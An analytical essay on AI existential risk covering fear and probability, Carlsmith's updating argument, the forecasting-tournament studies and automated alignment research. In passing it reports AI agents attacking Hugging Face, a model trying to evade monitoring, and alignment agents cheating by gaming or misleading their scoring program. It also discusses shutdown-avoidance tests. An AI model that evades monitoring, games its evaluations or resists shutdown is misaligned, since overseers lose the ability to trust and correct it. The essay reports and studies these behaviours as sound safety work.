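Hans Jonas, another German philosopher and a friend of Anders, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) for a "heuristics of fear", which means using fear to find out what we must protect. People often recognise what they value only when they picture losing it, just as illness teaches people the value of health. New technology may threaten things nobody has ever had to defend, such as the survival of humanity, so Jonas thought people had a duty to imagine the worst and let it move them. He meant fear on behalf of future generations, who can't yet object, rather than panic or worry about oneself.

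He added that when the outcome is uncertain and the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to one of great benefits, because they can live without the benefits and cannot undo the disaster. He also held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. Bostrom's surgery comparison challenges the claim that people can live without the benefits, since people who are dying cannot live without the cure.

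Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends emotions more broadly. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) she argues that fear, sympathy and indignation help people notice moral features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out. Suppose two technologies would each kill ten people a year, but one kills volunteers who profit from it and the other kills neighbours who were never asked. People are angrier about the second, and Roeser would say they are right to be. She accepts that emotions can be wrong, and wants people to examine them as they would any other judgement.

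Roeser's argument supports the discomfort many people feel when a few companies expose everyone to a risk. Häggström's taxi passenger is reacting to the driver's presumption as well as to the odds. But neither Roeser nor Jonas shows that fear indicates how likely a harm is. A person can learn from fear that extinction would be terrible and that nobody consented to it, and still not know whether the risk is 2% or 50%.

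Some evidence suggests that people decide badly without fear. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a card game in which some decks pay well but occasionally impose a huge loss. After some losses, healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from those decks, and mostly avoided them. Patients with damage to the front of the brain wanted to win and understood the game, but they had no such reaction. They kept returning to the risky decks and went bankrupt.

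Yet Loewenstein and colleagues also point out that the experimenters designed the risky decks to lose in the long run. In a game where the risky decks paid better overall, the fearless patients would have won. The healthy players had also drawn many cards before their fear became useful. Researchers have no such experience with superintelligence, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

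### The case against trusting fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotions can lead people to ignore probability altogether. He gives the example of Americans' reactions to the 11 September attacks and the letters containing anthrax in 2001. Parents rang doctors to demand vaccinations against exotic diseases, and people rushed to buy an antibiotic that most experts thought they did not need. The danger was real but extremely small for almost everyone who took precautions.

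Extinction is vivid and dreadful, so people might neglect its probability. Someone who cannot bear the thought of their children dying may demand a halt whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. That person needs something other than alarm to judge how likely extinction is.

Fear can also make people overlook benefits. Risky activities tend to have larger benefits, because people would not put up with them otherwise. But according to studies that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people tend to believe the opposite, seeing what they dislike as dangerous and useless and what they like as safe and useful. An AI enthusiast may underestimate the dangers for the same reason that a frightened person underestimates the benefits. AI scientists seem to resist this tendency fairly well, since the largest group in Bao and colleagues' survey saw both high risks and high benefits.

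Jonas's rule similarly fails to account for the danger of halting, which would also be a gamble if it left people exposed to a nuclear war that AI could have prevented.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe public panics in which concern about a problem explodes after a few vivid cases and then suddenly collapses. These panics typically begin without a sudden change in the underlying risk. September 2026 resembled the start of one, but hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company in July, so the risk itself may have changed.

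### Carlsmith on being more worried later

Carlsmith (2023) came to think his own calm had been a mistake. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he was still startled when he first used those of early 2023. His "gut" had not believed what he had been saying. *Predictable updating about AI risk* uses probability theory to explain the mistake.

Suppose you think there is an even chance that the next few years will raise your P(doom) to 30%, and an even chance that they will lower it to 2%. Your estimate today should be the average:

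0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%

Saying 5% today contradicts your own expectation that the evidence will leave you at 16% on average. To be consistent, you would have to be more worried now, before seeing the evidence.

Your estimate can still be more likely to rise than to fall. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. Seeing such a model would put their P(doom) at 50%, while seeing a disappointing one would put it at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They will probably become more worried, but the 80% chance of an 8-point rise is balanced by the 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

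The same rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. The chance that your estimate will ever grow to N times its current size should be at most 1 in N. Someone at 5% today should therefore see at most a one-in-six chance of ever reaching 30%. If they think the chance is higher, their estimate should already be above 5%. The rule also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, because that would multiply their estimated chance of avoiding doom by 100.

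Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures implied a risk of about 8% (5 ÷ 65) if such AI arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk warranted. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

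Some calm people can reasonably expect their worry to grow a little. Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill everyone aboard, so the risk of death is 8%. If a mile passes without a sign saying the river is safe, the risk rises to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless can expect to worry slightly more as it gets closer. This would not explain a jump from 8% to 50%, which would take evidence that surprised them.

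#### When future fear is not evidence

Carlsmith's argument works only if your future self will judge the danger better than you do now. He mentions people with a phobia of flying, who know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. Knowing this should not make them raise their estimate today.

Fear of AGI could be growing partly because AGI seems closer, since fear tends to grow as a danger approaches even if the danger stays the same. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, nine students agreed to tell a joke in front of their class a week later for $1. When the time came, six of them backed out, though they had probably learned nothing new about jokes or their classmates. None of the 49 students who had refused changed their minds.

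Carlsmith trusts his future self anyway, because he will have seen much more of what AI can do by then. This is reasonable for evidence such as the attack on Hugging Face, but less so for the shock of talking to a machine that sounds human. Someone who expects to be terrified in three years should ask what they expect to see. If they can name something they think is likely, they can take it into account today, but merely expecting the danger to feel closer is no reason to change their estimate.

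Carlsmith also warns people not to defend an old risk estimate for the sake of consistency. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should admit the mistake and move on.

### Explaining away other people's feelings

Each side also attributes the other's feelings to causes unrelated to the danger, which philosophers call debunking. Worried people accuse calm researchers of protecting their salaries, and calm people accuse worried researchers of belonging to a cult or advertising a product.

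#### Possible causes of calm

Many people who build AI own shares in the companies that employ them, but this seems to explain their silence about the danger better than their beliefs about it. Some workers in the Movchan survey kept quiet for fear of losing equity. Yet industry researchers in Field's survey were only slightly more inclined than academics to think catastrophic risks overstated, though most academics own no such shares. At Anthropic, Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more worried, and those employees probably own the most shares.

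Careers may matter more, because a researcher who has spent 20 years improving neural networks has a strong motive not to conclude that the work was dangerous. Hinton and Bengio reached that conclusion anyway, but most people would find it easier to accept after winning the field's highest prizes.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments is another candidate, but Field's survey gives only weak evidence for it.

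#### Possible causes of alarm

People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which probably explains much of why estimates at the Summit on Existential Security were so high. This doesn't show that the people at the summit were wrong, because people can also choose to work on a danger that is real, as doctors who specialise in malaria do.

LeCun blames effective altruists for spreading what he calls paranoia in the labs. Many of them know each other, read the same blogs and work for organisations with the same funders, so one person's fear could easily become everyone's. Lambert sees something similar at the frontier companies, especially Anthropic. He writes that he and his friends elsewhere agree that people there "operate with a religious energy", and he expects this to distort their forecasts. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.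 But he admits that many of these insiders bet on AI early and have been "right again and again" about what it would be able to do.

A fear that people catch from each other may still be accurate. Loewenstein and colleagues describe cage-reared monkeys that had no fear of snakes until they watched a wild-reared monkey react to one, and then became afraid almost at once. They learned the fear only from another monkey, but snakes are dangerous. Fear spreading within a close community also cannot explain why thousands of researchers, most of them outside it, gave a median estimate of 5%.

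Critics accuse AI companies of talking about extinction as marketing, to make their products seem powerful. Anthropic's preparations for a share sale made the accusation more plausible, but even Marcus and LeCun, who both dismiss talk of extinction, disagree about whether such talk attracts investors.

Lambert looked for signs of a campaign behind Coxon's resignation. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to spread the news. Lambert considers this normal practice rather than a plot to capture regulators, because nobody involved seems to have known how far the post would spread. Coxon also gave up shares by leaving when he did. The Financial Times reported that staff at a British government institute took leave because of the strain, which a share sale cannot explain.

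Marketing and the news business may still affect which fears reach the public. Lambert's simplest explanation for the spread of the story is that "fear sells". The most extreme view in a field can dominate the news even if everyone who holds it is sincere, so the amount of coverage is a bad measure of how many researchers agree with it.

#### When a debunking explanation should change an estimate

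Suppose you put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and then an AI researcher tells you that she is alarmed. You think a researcher like her would be alarmed 60% of the time if catastrophe were coming and 20% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, your new estimate should be

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

Now suppose you learn that all her friends are alarmed, and that she would have been alarmed 60% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The 0.2 becomes 0.6, and the answer is 10%. That is the estimate you had before you met her, because her alarm is no longer evidence either way. The estimate doesn't drop to zero, because a bad reason for believing in a danger is not evidence that the danger is absent.

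The same calculation applies to a calm researcher. If he would be calm 40% of the time before a catastrophe and 80% of the time otherwise, his calm should lower your estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to about 5%. If you then learn that his salary would have kept him calm 80% of the time in either case, your estimate should return to 10%.

Real influences are rarely this strong. Most people's views respond partly to evidence and partly to their surroundings, so learning about a researcher's salary or friends should usually reverse only part of the change that their opinion made to your estimate. If you never relied on their opinion, it should not change your estimate at all. For example, if you were persuaded by the argument that training does not control an AI's goals, you need to know whether that argument is sound, and the motives of the people who make it are irrelevant.

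Statements that go against the speaker's own interests or expectations deserve more weight. Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Greenblatt, who works on the danger of AI deceiving people, reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely seemed to be trying to deceive anyone.

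## Why the same level of concern leads to different decisions

Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, yet his company builds it. Häggström puts the risk at 10% or more and thinks companies should stop building it. Their figures cover different outcomes, but Amodei's example shows that someone can give a high estimate and still choose to build AI.

P(doom) is a forecast, and to decide what to do, people also need to know how their actions would change it. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 20%. The first thinks a halt would hold, and that safety research would meanwhile cut the risk to 5%. The second thinks a halt would collapse within a year and leave less careful companies in the lead, raising the risk to 25%. They are equally worried, but the first should campaign for a halt and the second should oppose it.

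| Who | Estimate | Verdict | Premise that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certain extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods | Stop | Nobody could recover from a first failure |
| Häggström | At least 10% | Stop | Companies may not impose such a risk without consent |
| Christiano | 15% over three years (loss of control) | Labs should stop work on better algorithms | AI that automates AI research could soon escape control |
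| Amodei | 25% (things go "really, really badly") | Go on, but more slowly | Authoritarian states must not build it first |
| Aaronson | About 2% (in 2023) | Regulate more | Even partial agreement with the warnings justifies caution |
| Marcus | Tells people not to worry about extinction | Regulate more | AI will do serious harm in other ways |
| LeCun | Not worried "at all" | No slowdown | Good engineering can prevent accidents |

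A single number also leaves out how much a person knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, or 4/6 if asked how plausible that is. Two researchers with the same evidence about AI might likewise report 17% and 67%, and a cautious regulator would want to hear both.

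People with similar estimates of the risk reach different decisions mostly because they disagree about whether very capable AI would resist control, whether others would stop too, whether waiting makes AI safer, and whose interests count.

### Would very capable AI resist control?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to work out why they disagreed about the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and two subject experts. All of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff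 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the political reaction to GPT-4 rather than anything the sceptics had said.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments fairly accurately.

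The concerned participants and the sceptics also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) of a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. Someone who expects people to lose control in 2450 can share most of the theory behind the alarm and still see no reason to stop building AI now.

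#### What each group said would change its mind

The participants also looked for events that would change their estimates if they happened by about 2030. The table gives each group's median answers, with the concerned group first. Before considering these events, the concerned group's estimate was 25% and the other group's was 0.10%.

| Event | Chance that it happens | Estimate of the risk if it does | By December 2026 |
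|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild" | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Not established |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | Not due until 2030 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | No sign of it |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | No |
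| Two major powers declare war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | No |
| An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | No |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Yes |

AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which would have surprised the concerned group even more than the sceptics. But neither group had expected mathematical success to change its estimate much, so the most impressive progress since 2023 gives them little reason to agree.

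The METR finding was the best candidate for narrowing the disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR made the finding, the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair thought the second result more likely, so on average they expected their disagreement to shrink by about 5%.

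The attack on Hugging Face came closer to this event than anything else has. The sceptics had said that demonstrations might persuade them where theoretical arguments had not, and the attack was a demonstration. But nobody has shown that the agents could have avoided shutdown or survived on their own. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI has also said that its Astra model sometimes tries to evade monitoring. That is still well short of evading shutdown, but a sceptic whose view has not changed at all since 2023 should explain why.

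The concerned group has seen little to reassure it. Its list of five alignment researchers included Christiano, who has become more worried this autumn, and Soares, who still expects disaster. The other three would all have to halve their estimates. Both groups said they would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Those people might have seen new evidence, but this answer also suggests that people's views of AI depend heavily on whom they trust.

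#### The Institute's later forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous math problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI reached that milestone about a year after the forecast. Most of the panel's forecasts also predicted much less progress than the heads of AI companies did, so the experts may have underestimated how soon AI would gain other abilities too.

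In May and June 2026 the Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

| Chance of the catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

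In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts thought faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. These figures cannot be compared with the 2023 ones because the Institute asked different people about a less extreme outcome. But they show that an expert's P(doom) can vary fivefold depending on the scenario the expert has in mind.

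We can't tell from past accuracy which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament, on which superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall. Many more questions resolve in 2030, when the Institute hopes to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

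A direct test would give a frontier model what looks like a real chance to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Many sceptics have said they would become more worried if the model took the chance and succeeded. If it didn't, the result would apply only to that model, and only if the model had not recognised the test.

### Would others stop too?

The argument from competition depends on the chance that a rival would go ahead alone, which nobody has measured.

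The forecasts of an international pause are the closest we have to a measurement, and they support opposite conclusions. The concerned group thought a pause would cut the risk from 25% to 9%, which is a strong reason to campaign for one, but gave it only a 5% chance of happening, so there is also a strong case for not relying on it. However, the forecasts date from 2023, and the heads of several leading companies have since supported a slowdown.

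Governments might also intervene. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The suspension suggests that a government will act when it sees a threat, but limiting who can use a model doesn't stop anyone from training the next one.

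A voluntary halt could also fail even if every company were honest and usually right. Any one of them could build AGI alone, so the most optimistic company decides whether it happens, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose building AGI is too dangerous, and each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% with five companies (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% with ten.

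*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a remedy. A company that is alone in thinking AGI safe could treat the others' restraint as evidence that it is wrong. In theory, sufficiently rational actors would make this adjustment without talking to each other. But the company would have to believe that its rivals were holding back because they feared the technology, not because they lacked chips.

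We would learn more from a conditional offer to pause than from another forecast. The leading company could promise to stop training for six months if named rivals did the same and let inspectors check. If the rivals accepted and complied, the argument that companies must keep going because their rivals will would be much weaker. If they refused, people who want to stop would know that governments would have to compel a pause. The test would have to include China, since many developers who are worried about AGI give China as their reason for continuing.

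### Does waiting make AI safer?

The value of a delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, as in Bostrom's timing model. Two studies from August 2026 bear on how much of that research AI could do.

#### AI agents fixing known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten problems that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes on a single chip for each attempt. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that badly damaged the model's general abilities.

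In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans.

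The contest wasn't fair, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents would be useful even if their average idea was worse. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version then scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment matters because people may one day have to rely on weaker AI to align stronger AI.

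The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck, though some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Chen and colleagues caught this cheating but point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

#### AI models judging research proposals

Much of alignment research can't be scored, because nobody can yet measure whether a method would control a superintelligence, so researchers have to judge which ideas are promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can make these judgments. They showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance (50%). The estimate for human researchers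 was 77%.

The human figure slightly overstates the experts' performance. Researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time.

In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the models, unlike the people, never had a chance to confer. One of the researchers agreed that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of people who had discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. So the study shows that AI is poor at judging safety research, but also gives some reason to doubt that experts are good at it.

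#### How each side reads the results

A worried builder can take the first study as a reason to continue. If today's models can fix in two days what people have struggled with, better models might fix harder problems, and a lab can't use those models until someone has built them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project in which agents closed 97% of the performance gap on one well-defined alignment problem for about $18,000. Builders can also hope that AI will help with evaluation. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI's output.

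Someone who wants to stop can answer that the agents succeeded because other people had already built the tests, and that the failure that kills everyone might be one nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues accept that some failures have no benchmark, and that others may appear only after days of independent work. They also warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Automation would then speed up the dangerous part of the field more than the part meant to make it safe. An AI trying to mislead its supervisors would also succeed most easily in research that nobody can score.

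The results support a third position better than either of these. If existing models can already do useful safety research, a lab could stop training stronger ones and run thousands of these agents on the problems it can measure. People would have to work on the rest, at least until models get better at judging research.

Researchers could test whether automated research transfers by hiding an entire type of failure from the agents, letting them train a model, and then checking whether that failure had also become rarer. Labs could also publish what they learn when they wait. An account of which risks Anthropic reduced during its present delay would be better evidence than any model of a hypothetical pause.

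### Whose interests count?

People can agree about all of this and still reach different decisions. In Bostrom's model, for example, the best length of time to wait can grow from months to more than a decade if people give some weight to future generations.

Two studies seem to suggest that ethical differences explain little of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morality. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise traced their groups' disagreement to different expectations and ideas about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

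But both studies looked at why people disagree about the size of the risk. Someone's ethics could have almost no effect on their estimate and still determine what they do about the risk. Two people who both put it at 10% may make different decisions only because one counts the quadrillions of people who might live later and the other is thinking of a parent with a fatal disease.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept on everyone's behalf. Many of the sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high. One argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance that most of humanity dies just as they would to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

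No experiment can show whose interests count, but a survey could show how much researchers' views on that question affect their decisions. It would ask the same researchers how large they think the risk is, what they think about building AGI, and how much of their own life they would give up for people not yet born. None of the large surveys has done this. Field's smaller survey asked when people should build AGI, but not whose interests respondents had in mind.
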